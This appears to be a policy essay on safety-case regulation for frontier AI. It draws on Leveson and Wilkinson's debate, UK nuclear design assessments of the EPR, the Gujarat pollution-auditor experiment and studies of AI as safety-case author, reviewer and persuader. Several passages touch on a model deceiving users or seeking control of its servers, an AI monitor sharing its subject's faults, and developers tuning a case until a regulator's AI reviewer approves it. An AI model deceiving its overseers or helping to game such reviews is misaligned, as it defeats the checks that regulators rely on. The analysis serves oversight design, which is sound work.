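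A shorter document could also give an outside assessor of an AI model too little detail to find what the developer has missed, and a brief summary is easier to make persuasive than a complete set of test results. Haddon-Cave was mostly thinking of organisations that manage their own risks and need a document their staff will read. A regulator could ask for a short argument and keep the right to inspect everything behind it.

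### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, first circulated in 2011, she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. In traditional safety engineering, engineers instead start from the accidents they want to prevent and search for ways the system could cause them.

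Leveson's argument concerns sincere engineers, whereas the economists' models of persuasion assume that the developer knows it has chosen a favourable test. A regulator can make strategic developers register their tests in advance and disclose every result. But these measures would not help much against confirmation bias, because a sincere engineer might register the wrong test and never think of the right one. The Nimrod project seems to have suffered from both problems. Haddon-Cave accused BAE Systems of concealing its unfinished work, and everybody involved assumed that the aircraft was safe.

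The bias could also spread to the assessor. In an email discussion preserved as *NYTimes* (2014), the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarises Leveson as saying that a safety case leads regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they ought to be adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why, if so, the company engineers who approve designs on behalf of the American aviation regulator do not suffer badly from the same bias. His example has looked less reassuring since two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the regulator had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees.

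Another contribution to the same debate, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that some companies submit the same evidence for the same equipment under both safety case regimes and ordinary aviation certification. The writer saw no systematic difference in how people approached them. This is one practitioner's impression, but it suggests that confirmation bias may affect every kind of approval. The writer did see bias where a standard set only weak requirements for software that a company claimed was "proven in use". That claim is close to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

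Other specialists take the objection about confirmation bias seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some of Leveson's criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies only write the case at the end of development. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

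### Wilkinson's reply

Peter Wilkinson answered Leveson in a review he wrote in December 2011 and revised in 2014, while he was advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its Deepwater Horizon investigation. He knew the subject well but was hardly neutral. He had helped develop the British regime while working in HSE's offshore division from 1991 to 2001, and had then been the main designer of Australia's offshore safety regulator.

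Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim. His objection about the missing source is fair, but by his account the data begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so they cannot show whether accidents became more or less common when the rule changed.

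He also thinks that Leveson relied too much on Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed safety case. It is reasonable to object to judging a whole approach by one disaster, but supporters of safety cases should be careful with this objection because they could dismiss any failure as a flawed case. To make the objection useful to a legislature, they would have to say in advance which features make a regime sound, and then check whether regimes with those features have fewer accidents.

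The two also disagree about what to compare safety cases with. Leveson points to the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which have a strong safety record under more detailed rules. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs all of those submarines and uses only a few designs, whereas offshore installations have many operators, and even similar platforms usually differ in design and equipment. Detailed rules work best when equipment is standard. Frontier AI resembles the offshore industry in this respect, since a handful of companies build models in different ways and change them often.

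Wilkinson adds that detailed rules also assume safety, because they imply that a company will be safe if it follows them. A company that follows every rule may be just as complacent as one with an accepted safety case. If so, replacing safety cases with a list of compulsory tests would not cure confirmation bias. It would mainly move the risk of overlooking a hazard from the developer to whoever wrote the list.

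As evidence that safety cases help, Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that they improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. For some organisations, writing one was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. Vectra found mixed views about whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that they were worth the cost. In one or two instances, the expense could apparently make it uneconomic to keep operating. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits and disadvantages, so its review is largely the same kind of evidence as HSE's opinion surveys.

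Wilkinson and Leveson agree that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are rare and have many influences besides the safety case, and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented a disaster. Counting ordinary injuries doesn't fill the gap, because a company with few falls and cuts may still be close to an explosion. Sujan's (2016) review of six British industries also notes concerns about the lack of evidence. Habli and colleagues observe that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, so a regulator that rejected safety cases for this reason would have trouble finding a better-proven replacement.

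Wilkinson accepts Leveson's central point about confirmation bias and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much weight on rigorously challenging each case. He criticises her for paying too little attention to the regulator's role. Both inquiries support him. Railtrack was assessing its own customers, and QinetiQ approved reports it had not read, so neither challenged the cases rigorously. The offshore record is less clear, since even HSE's specialists obtained tangible improvements from only about a tenth of their queries.

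He also mentions that British and Australian regulators seemed to have higher status and better pay than their American counterparts, at least in the past. An AI regulator would have to recruit from a small group of specialists whom developers pay extremely well, and then give them the time and computing power to look for evidence that the developer is wrong.

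## Evidence from UK nuclear design assessment

Most offshore companies wrote safety cases for platforms that were already operating, and the few cases that HSE received at the design stage often came too late to change much. Britain's nuclear regulator examines reactor designs years before construction starts. Its process is the closest precedent for requiring an AI developer to make a safety case before training a model, and the regulator has published detailed records of what reactor companies changed in response to its assessments.

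### Permission at each stage

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 bars anyone from operating a reactor without a nuclear site licence (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licence and may attach any conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety.

To build a reactor, a company needs both a licence and documents that justify the safety of construction. ONR can order the company to halt construction and not restart without ONR's consent. It can also set hold points, where work stops until ONR has assessed a safety report. ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024) describes a pre-construction report, a pre-commissioning report and a pre-operational report. ONR must accept the pre-construction report before the company pours structural concrete for any building that matters to nuclear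 safety. If the company changes the design during construction, it must justify the change, and ONR can require the company to get consent before each stage of the modification.

An AI regulator could set similar hold points before training, internal use and release. The developer would not have to prove everything at the start, because each later safety case could draw on tests that were impossible earlier. A rule modelled on the one for nuclear design changes would also cover a developer that retrained its model after acceptance.

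### Assessing a reactor on paper

A reactor company can ask ONR and the Environment Agency to examine its design before anyone has chosen a site. ONR introduced this generic design assessment (GDA) in 2007 so that it could raise objections before construction began. GDA is voluntary, and a company can instead apply directly for a site licence.

The first assessments had four steps. After the preparatory first step, assessors examined the company's safety claims, then the arguments for them, and finally the evidence. They read only a sample of the documents. If they found a serious problem that the company could probably solve, they recorded it as a GDA Issue, and nobody could start safety-related construction of the reactor buildings until the company had resolved it. They left less urgent problems, called Assessment Findings, for the company that would build the reactor.

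A successful design receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which lasts ten years. After issuing it, ONR does not reopen matters it has settled unless the design changes or new developments arise, according to its *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012). This protects the company from endless demands for more evidence. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, such demands would make companies give up early.

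ONR will not assess a design that is too vague. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) warns that assessing such a design could make ONR part of the company's design process. A company with only a concept for a whole plant can get a statement on whether it has any obvious "showstoppers", but not full acceptance. An AI developer's plan for a training run would probably count as a concept. Engineers can calculate from drawings how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, but nobody can work out from a training plan whether the finished model will deceive its users.

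### The EPR's backup system

In 2007 the French companies EDF and AREVA submitted the design of a large reactor, the EPR. Operators run the reactor through its control and instrumentation systems, which also shut it down automatically when something goes wrong. The original design relied on two computer systems for this protection, Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000. EDF and AREVA claimed that the first would fail once in 100,000 times it was needed and the second once in 10,000. If the two failed independently, both would fail only once in a billion times.

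HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* rejected this reasoning in 2009. Nuclear standards normally allow a company to claim no better than one failure in 10,000 for a computer-based system. The same firm had originally developed both systems, so one software error might disable both. The systems were also closely connected, and less important equipment could send commands to the reactor's shutdown system. At Sizewell B, an existing British reactor, the combined claim for a computer system and its separate hardware backup was no better than one failure in 10 million for the most frequent faults.

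When EDF and AREVA tried more modest, credible figures in their safety case, the estimated risk from the whole reactor rose close to, or beyond, the level that HSE would normally tolerate, so they had to change the design.

HSE formally objected in April 2009 and asked whether a hardware backup was reasonably practicable. Olkiluoto 3, an EPR under construction in Finland, already had one, which suggested that it was. Later that year EDF and AREVA agreed to add a backup that did not use computers, and to let information flow only outwards from the main protection system, with any exceptions justified case by case. They also reduced their claims for the two computer systems.

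| System | Original claim: one failure in | Revised claim: one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | – | 1,000 |
| All systems together, if independent | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The combined figure is the same, but it now rests on claims that engineers might be able to support. EDF and AREVA later committed to running 500 statistical tests on SPPA-T2000. If it passes all of them, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate will be about 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. That would support the revised claim of 1 per cent, but it is 60 times the failure rate originally claimed. The result is reliable only if the tests resemble real emergencies.

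The backup also makes the claim of independence more believable. If a shared software error disabled both computer systems once in every 100,000 times they were needed (an invented figure), the original design would fail about that often, rather than once in a billion times. Adding a backup that used no software and failed once in 1,000 times would cut this to roughly once in 100 million.

When the fourth step ended in 2011, EDF and AREVA had promised a backup but had not supplied its detailed design, so ONR made this a GDA Issue. According to ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), they then submitted 24 documents, and ONR sent back 13 sets of questions. In a separate analysis for the safety case, EDF and AREVA discovered that their two computer systems shared some hardware and software components, which they planned to replace.

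ONR closed the issue before engineers had finished designing the backup. The reliability figures came from existing modules that AREVA had to develop further, so ONR required the future operator to complete the analysis before safety equipment arrived on site. ONR had therefore accepted a credible plan as well as a design. An AI regulator that accepted plans for safeguards would also need the power to check that the developer carried them out.

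Finnish and French regulators joined the British in a public statement about the same weakness, so EDF and AREVA would probably have made some improvement without the British assessment. At Flamanville 3 in France, where the design was further advanced, the companies duplicated some safety functions across the two existing computer systems instead of adding a hardware backup. ONR (2024) has since pointed out that the British solution also prevents hackers from attacking the backup through software.

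### Insulation, fuel pools and fire doors

The EPR's original insulation was made of fibres. If a pipe burst, loose fibres could clog the filters protecting the cooling system, or reach the fuel and make it overheat. Sizewell B had mostly avoided this problem by using metal foil. The assessors asked EDF and AREVA to show that their choice reduced risk as far as was reasonably practicable, but the companies' tests did not show this. NNB GenCo, the EDF company building the EPR at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, replaced almost all the fibrous material near the reactor, but did not submit the formal design change until 2020, about seven years after ONR had accepted the generic design. Engineers had to rearrange equipment because the new insulation took up more space, and test pumps again because it would produce different debris in an accident. EDF has since adopted a similar approach for its next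 French reactor design, the EPR2.

The spent fuel pool raised a problem closer to those in AI safety cases. EDF and AREVA had left certain leaks out of their analysis as too unlikely to matter. ONR expects a company to support such an argument rigorously, and not to use it to avoid working out the consequences. ONR made the companies analyse what would happen if the leaks occurred, and they added extra barriers around openings in the pool and the adjoining reactor cavity. An AI developer that argued its model was very unlikely to seek control of its own servers could likewise have to show what its other safeguards would do if the argument were wrong.

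A third change was much simpler. The original design relied on staff to keep fire doors shut, and ONR wanted equipment that would detect an open door. EDF and AREVA added a monitoring system like the one at Olkiluoto 3.

### Why the companies could respond with engineering

In all these cases, engineers understood how the accident could happen. They had accepted methods for estimating how often equipment would fail, and international standards for designing it. For three of the problems, the regulator could also point to another reactor that already had a solution. Under those conditions, a company can turn an objection into a list of tasks and be fairly confident that completing them will satisfy the regulator.

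An AI assessor who doubted that a model was honest could not point to another company that had solved the problem. The developer might commission research without knowing whether it would produce an answer, and could find it cheaper to argue with the assessor. The nuclear record therefore supports reversing the burden of proof most strongly for AI hazards that have known engineering remedies, such as the theft of a model through poor computer security.

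The EPR's backup suggests a partial solution for less well understood hazards, because it let EDF and AREVA rely less on systems whose reliability they could not prove. An AI developer could use ordinary software to restrict what a model can do, or require human approval for dangerous actions. A second AI model that monitored the first would offer less protection if similar training had given both the same faults. The comparison with reactors is limited, because a reactor is fairly safe after shutdown if it still has cooling, whereas switching off an AI model does not undo a cyberattack or retrieve weapon instructions it has already given someone.

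### Four assessments and the designs that are missing

ONR has completed four generic design assessments, and the reactor companies paid for them. ONR (2022) disclosed its costs for each assessment, including specialist contractors.

| Reactor | Assessment period | Cost to ONR |
|---|---|---|
| EPR | 2007–2012 | £31.0 million |
| AP1000 | 2007–2017, with a pause of several years | £34.5 million |
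| UK ABWR | 2013–2017 | £34.0 million |
| UK HPR1000 | 2017–2022 | £41.9 million |

These figures leave out the Environment Agency's costs and what the reactor companies spent, which was probably much more. ONR does not hold those figures, so its records cannot support the comparison the offshore researchers made between spending on engineering and spending on documents.

For the EPR, ONR examined over 4,000 documents, asked more than 1,630 formal questions and held around 600 technical meetings. EDF and AREVA made 82 design changes, about one for every 20 questions. Some of the changes came from experience on other EPR projects, and the count doesn't measure how much each change reduced the risk.

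The timing of the design changes fits the theory that companies invest most in safety when acceptance depends on it. EDF and AREVA agreed 28 of the 82 changes by the end of the fourth step, and the other 54 during the following year, while they were resolving the 31 GDA Issues. That last phase accounted for about a quarter of ONR's costs but two-thirds of the changes. EDF wanted to start building at Hinkley Point and knew it could not do so while any issue remained open. However, assessors had already spent four years finding the problems, and the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 prompted some of the later changes.

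These records cover only the designs that companies submitted. Two of the first four dropped out partway through, and ONR's guidance does not explain why. A company might withdraw because it expects to fail, or because it has lost its customer. Other companies may never have applied. Suppose ten companies want to sell reactors in Britain, but six decide that proving safety would cost too much. ONR's reports would describe four reactors that became safer, and the rule would look like a success even though it had driven away most of the designs, perhaps including some safer than those submitted.

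### The dispute over 7,000 design changes

In January 2024 NNB GenCo announced that Hinkley Point C would cost more and take longer than planned. It said it had adapted the design "to meet British regulations with 7,000 design changes", adding 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. Journalists widely blamed ONR for these increases, and ONR reviewed its own influence on the design.

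ONR could not identify all 7,000 changes. It thought about 5,000 dated from the basic design work of 2014–18 and 2,000 from the detailed design stage in 2019. NNB GenCo had classed only 7 per cent of the later group, or about 140, as having a significant impact, and some of those affected cost or schedule rather than nuclear safety. Many of the other changes were small corrections to documents. ONR estimated that the changes agreed during its assessment had added less than 5 per cent to the concrete and steel in the main buildings. The rest of the increase came from factors such as local ground conditions and improvements that NNB GenCo had chosen to make.

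However, counting design changes or the concrete they require can understate their effect. NNB GenCo said the new control and ventilation arrangements had increased the number of cabinets for the main protection system from 18 to 36. The extra cabinets produce more heat and need more cooling, and two buildings needed an additional floor. ONR accepted that redesigning those buildings took considerable effort, even though the extra floors used little concrete.

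ONR concluded that the changes it reviewed were proportionate. This is hard to accept in full, because ONR was judging its own work and did not have cost figures for some of the changes, including the new insulation and the fire-door monitors. Its narrower claim that a large share of the 7,000 changes had little to do with nuclear safety is more persuasive.

### Why nobody argued about the cost

Under the as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) test, EDF and AREVA could have refused any change whose cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ONR reports that they never argued that a change's cost was grossly disproportionate, even when the work proved harder than they had expected. Neither did NNB GenCo. ONR takes this as evidence that the changes were reasonable.

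A company might also stay silent because arguing costs more than giving in. Suppose a measure costs £10 million and is worth only £1 million in safety, but proving this to the regulator would delay construction by two months at £8 million a month. The company saves £6 million by accepting the measure, even if it is certain to win the argument. A default-halt rule makes this more likely because the company loses money for as long as the dispute lasts. An AI developer racing to release its model might agree to a nearly useless safeguard for the same reason.

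ALARP can also oblige a company to spend £3 million on a measure that prevents harm worth £1 million, if the regulator doesn't consider a cost of three times the benefit grossly disproportionate. Requiring this margin makes more sense when risk estimates are unreliable, because the measure would be worth its cost if the true harm were four times the estimate. Risk estimates are less reliable for AI than for reactors, which strengthens the case for a margin but also makes it easier for a regulator to demand almost anything.

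### The 2025 Taskforce

In February 2025 the Prime Minister announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, later led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways to deliver nuclear projects faster and at lower cost without making them less safe. In an interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) said that many of the people it consulted wanted a different approach to ALARP. They thought companies and regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" in a way that encouraged excessive caution and made people reluctant to challenge each other.

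In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and named regulation as a central reason for the industry's decline. He argued that the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success", so regulators gain little by approving a good project quickly. He also blamed the industry, where many companies have little competition and therefore little financial reason to fight expensive demands from regulators. Frontier AI developers compete much more fiercely, so they would probably resist costly safeguards more often, including some worth having.

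The Taskforce also found problems outside safety cases. Up to six regulators could oversee a single defence project, with none in charge. New reactors of a familiar type had to go through a separate legal process to justify their benefits, which Fingleton thought duplicated later stages. Developers also had to do long environmental studies for each site, and he proposed letting them pay into a nature fund instead. These costs would exist even if Britain had no safety cases, so critics of burden reversal cannot count the full cost of British nuclear power against it.

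Fingleton did not publish sources for his case studies because he wanted people to speak openly. Readers therefore cannot check how much of the evidence came from companies that would save money under weaker rules. He described the industry's safety record as excellent and said he did not intend to weaken safety.

His 47 recommendations included creating a single commission to make the final decision on major projects and having ministers set a national standard for tolerable risk. He also wanted companies to write safety cases for their own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". He proposed replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of whether a measure was proportionate to the risk. The law firm Burges Salmon had suggested nearly the same test to the Taskforce. The new test should reduce wasteful spending, but it would also make it easier for companies to refuse measures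 whose benefits are real but hard to estimate.

The UK government accepted all the recommendations in principle in the November 2025 Budget. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that ministers have since published a plan to immediately appoint one lead regulator for each project and to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Britain is keeping nuclear licensing while trying to make it cheaper to satisfy. Projects approved under the new arrangements will show whether companies cut waste, safety work or both, but reactors take so long to build that this evidence will be slow to emerge.

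### Making safety cases easier to use

The EPR assessment shows that a large safety case can still be hard to check. HSE complained in 2009 that the document rarely linked its claims about control and instrumentation to supporting evidence. A revised version put references at the end of each chapter section, so assessors still could not always tell which reference supported which claim. ONR later made EDF and AREVA build a clear trail from claims to arguments to evidence. That work improved the document more than the reactor, but it also made gaps in the evidence easier to find.

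The industry has recognised the problem. Haddon-Cave gave his 2017 speech at a conference on "fit for purpose" safety cases held by the Nuclear Industry Association and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. He said that some consultants wrote long documents to justify their invoices, and repeated Lord Cullen's advice that a safety case need only list the methods used and where to find the details. He also warned against the diagrams engineers use to summarise a safety argument, some of which were yards long and gave false comfort because they looked thorough.

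Haddon-Cave passed on a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about "apologetic" safety cases. In these, a company that finds a redesign too expensive admits that something does not quite work but explains why this is acceptable. An assessor would have to notice the excuse and insist on the redesign, as HSE did with the EPR's computer systems, because shortening the document would not make the system safer.

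ONR has tried to reduce the work of assessment in other ways. Its 2024 guidance replaces the original four steps with three, which should take about four years. Companies must agree the scope and identify gaps in their case during the first year, so that fewer problems remain at the end. They can also make more use of documents they wrote for foreign regulators, adding only what Britain requires. AI developers could save much writing in the same way if several countries demanded safety cases for the same model.

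## Experiments on auditors, disclosure and persuasion

No one has randomly assigned some companies to a default-halt rule and compared them with the rest. Britain changed its rules for oil platforms and railways while other things were changing too, so the effect of those rules is hard to isolate. However, researchers have run controlled experiments on some of the steps a safety case regime depends on. The most useful one, on factory pollution in western India, tested whether companies behave differently when their assessors report the truth.

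### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors had to visit in three seasons and measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing an inaccurate report.

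*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors routinely made up readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For most plants, the auditors reported readings just below the limit, which would attract little attention.

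A clean report was therefore almost useless to the regulator. Out of every 100 plants, 41 met the particulate limit, but auditors passed 93. Even if those 93 included all 41 that met the limit, only 44 per cent of the passed plants were compliant, compared with 41 per cent of all plants.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund based auditors' pay on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

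The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year, using the researchers' estimates for all the pollutants they studied.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges measured again | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The reform eliminated about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. A passing reading was correct at most 66 per cent of the time under the usual system and up to 92 per cent under the reformed one. A regulator that needed 90 per cent confidence could not have relied on the usual audits, but might have been able to rely on the reformed ones.

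Audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant when working under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups faced the same limits and penalties, so this is direct evidence that more truthful assessment can make companies deal with the underlying problem. The size of the effect is less certain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

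The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants did almost all the cleaning up. Plants apparently responded to the penalties they could expect in practice. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

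A default-halt rule would severely penalise any developer whose case fell short, so it might also motivate those just below the standard. But developers would have to believe that the regulator would refuse them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10 per cent of the sampled plants in the year before the experiment. Honest assessors would probably achieve much less under an AI regulator that had never stopped a release.

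Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group submitted no audit. Some claimed that the rule did not cover them, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the usual system were avoiding the audit. A default-halt rule makes such avoidance harder, because a developer that submits nothing is not allowed to release its model.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat measurements, since auditors could have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits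 worth $7,300, but the cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution. Two years is too short to find out whether auditors would eventually have colluded with the people checking them.

The payment reform would be fairly easy to copy in AI. A levy on developers could pay assessors through a central fund, so that they would not be judging their own customers as Railtrack did. Outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies by agreement with those companies, which makes them more like auditors under the old Gujarat system than auditors assigned by a regulator. Random assignment would be harder because there are few qualified evaluators and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. For markets with this problem, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

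The repeat measurements would work for only some AI hazards. An engineering college could sample the same chimney with the same equipment, and an AI assessor could repeat a developer's test of whether its model helps with dangerous chemistry. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting deception, so two honest assessors could repeat each other's tests for it and both be wrong.

### When companies leave out bad results

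A developer can also mislead an assessor without stating anything false, by leaving out unfavourable results. The economic theory of disclosure predicts that this fails, because a sceptical assessor assumes the worst about anything missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021) tested this prediction in a laboratory game. One player had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a second player then had to act on whatever the first had disclosed. The players earned cash, partly according to their decisions.

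Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have anticipated this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

An assessor who trusts developers too much can let bad systems through and also reduce developers' investment in safety. Suppose that models have safety scores from 1 to 5, and that each developer knows its model's score but can withhold it. If the assessor treats a missing score as a 1, a developer that improves its model from 1 to 3 gains two points of credit. If the assessor treats a missing score as 2.5, developers with scores of 1 or 2 will withhold them. Improving from 1 to 3 then earns only half a point, and improving from 1 to 2 earns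 nothing.

Expert assessors have an advantage over the players in this game because they can demand missing information, as HSE's specialists often did offshore. But assessors of frontier AI may get very little of the feedback that makes people more sceptical. An assessor who overlooks a missing test for a rare catastrophe will usually see nothing go wrong, and may become more trusting as a result.

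A VoxEU column on research into voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers "help customers to understand the sound of silence". An AI regulator could help its own assessors in the same way by publishing a list of tests and requiring developers to report each result or explain why they had none. Assessors would then notice an omission without having to think of the missing test themselves.

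### How engineers read safety arguments

Few experiments test how people judge safety cases. The most informative kind would give experienced assessors safety cases for systems with known faults and record which cases they accepted. The closest published studies test narrower questions, such as whether people understand a diagram.

Many engineers present safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram in which boxes and arrows link a main claim to smaller claims and then to evidence. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the structure of the argument. The experiment was more about how people write a safety case than how they judge one. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical systems, cites "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias and objects that the notation has few ways to express doubt. But engineers who write in prose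 also usually set out to show that the system is safe, so changing the notation might not remove much of the bias.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that better practice does not require new notations or tools. It says that organisations that treat a safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after they have made the important decisions, when confirmation bias is hardest to avoid. This is plausible and fits the Nimrod inquiry, but it is expert opinion, not an experimental result.

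The evidence on whether diagrams help readers is slightly better. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) gave one group risk information as graphics and another the same kind of information as text. Both groups understood it equally well, but the graphics group spent 23 per cent less time on each task. That saving would help anyone assessing a 1,000-page document. However, the participants answered questions about information in front of them, whereas an assessor also has to notice what the developer has left out.

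Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, warn that repeating an assumption may also make an assessor more confident than the system deserves. They recommend stating each assumption once, at the highest level where it applies. Their advice draws on general psychological research, and they did not test it on assessors.

Experiments therefore do little to settle the dispute between Leveson and Wilkinson over confirmation bias.

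### AI as author and reviewer

Developers can now use AI to draft their safety cases, which makes the cases cheaper to produce, but their staff may learn much less about the system as a result. Offshore managers said that preparing a safety case had revealed risks they did not know about. Bloomfield (2025) similarly argues in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* that struggling with a case sometimes leads people to produce a good one, because it helps them understand the system.

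In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA surveyed 14 works on using language models for safety cases and similar arguments. Eight included some test of how well the approach worked, but the tests were weak. Some quizzed models about notation, although the answers were in online manuals. Others asked models to reproduce published examples that they might have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown the approach to be effective.

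Models have improved so much since that survey that it is a poor guide to how well they can write a safety case now. Its point about human oversight is still relevant. Checking a machine-written argument is a different task from writing one, and Graydon and Lehman found that nobody knew how well engineers check such arguments.

The evidence is more encouraging when AI looks for faults in a case that people have written. In a study reported in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), eight practitioners used a language model to suggest objections to safety arguments and added about 32 per cent of its suggestions to their cases. The model and the practitioners each found some objections that the other had missed. In a separate assessment of 171 suggestions, only about 5 per cent contained irreparable errors.

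Mistakes also matter less when AI acts as a critic, because a mistaken objection wastes an engineer's time, whereas a mistaken reassurance could get an unsafe system accepted. But a critic can produce so many objections that people overlook the important ones. Bloomfield asked two models to find weaknesses in a project's safety argument and reports that they found the general category of the objection Bloomfield considered most important, but missed the objection itself.

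Bloomfield also used the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many objections both models had missed, much as biologists estimate a fish population from how many tagged fish they catch again. Suppose each model finds 24 objections and 8 appear on both lists. Together they have found 40, and the estimated total is 24 × 24 / 8 = 72, so about 32 remain undiscovered. Bloomfield's own figures were similar, with about 40 found out of an estimated 70. The method assumes that the models search independently. If similar training leads them to the same objections, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Bloomfield calls the result speculative, but it is a good reason not to treat two models' agreement as proof that a safety case is complete.

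In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review whole safety arguments from healthcare, automotive engineering and computing. The models identified and described some real problems, but they also invented things and made comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. The best model tested, DeepSeek-R1, is now well behind the frontier, so current models would probably do better.

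AI review could help most with long documents. Yu and colleagues note that people reviewing hundreds of pages may fall back on checking the presentation instead of the argument. A model could read every page of every report, and might well have spotted the Nimrod's open hazards in the reports that QinetiQ had not read, but it could not have found a trend in fuel leaks that nobody had recorded. An assessor needs access to the system and the power to order new tests to find such a trend.

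Regulators also need to know whether an AI reviewer is biased towards certain kinds of argument. According to *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026), researchers have paid limited attention to detecting bias in automated evaluation. The problem would be worse if a developer could test its safety case on the regulator's model and revise it until the model approved it.

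### AI as persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for cash prizes. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for charity.

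AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. This suggests a regulator could make AI-written safety cases less persuasive by limiting their length. But a short case could still be very persuasive, since the limited AI was as effective as some of the world's best debaters.

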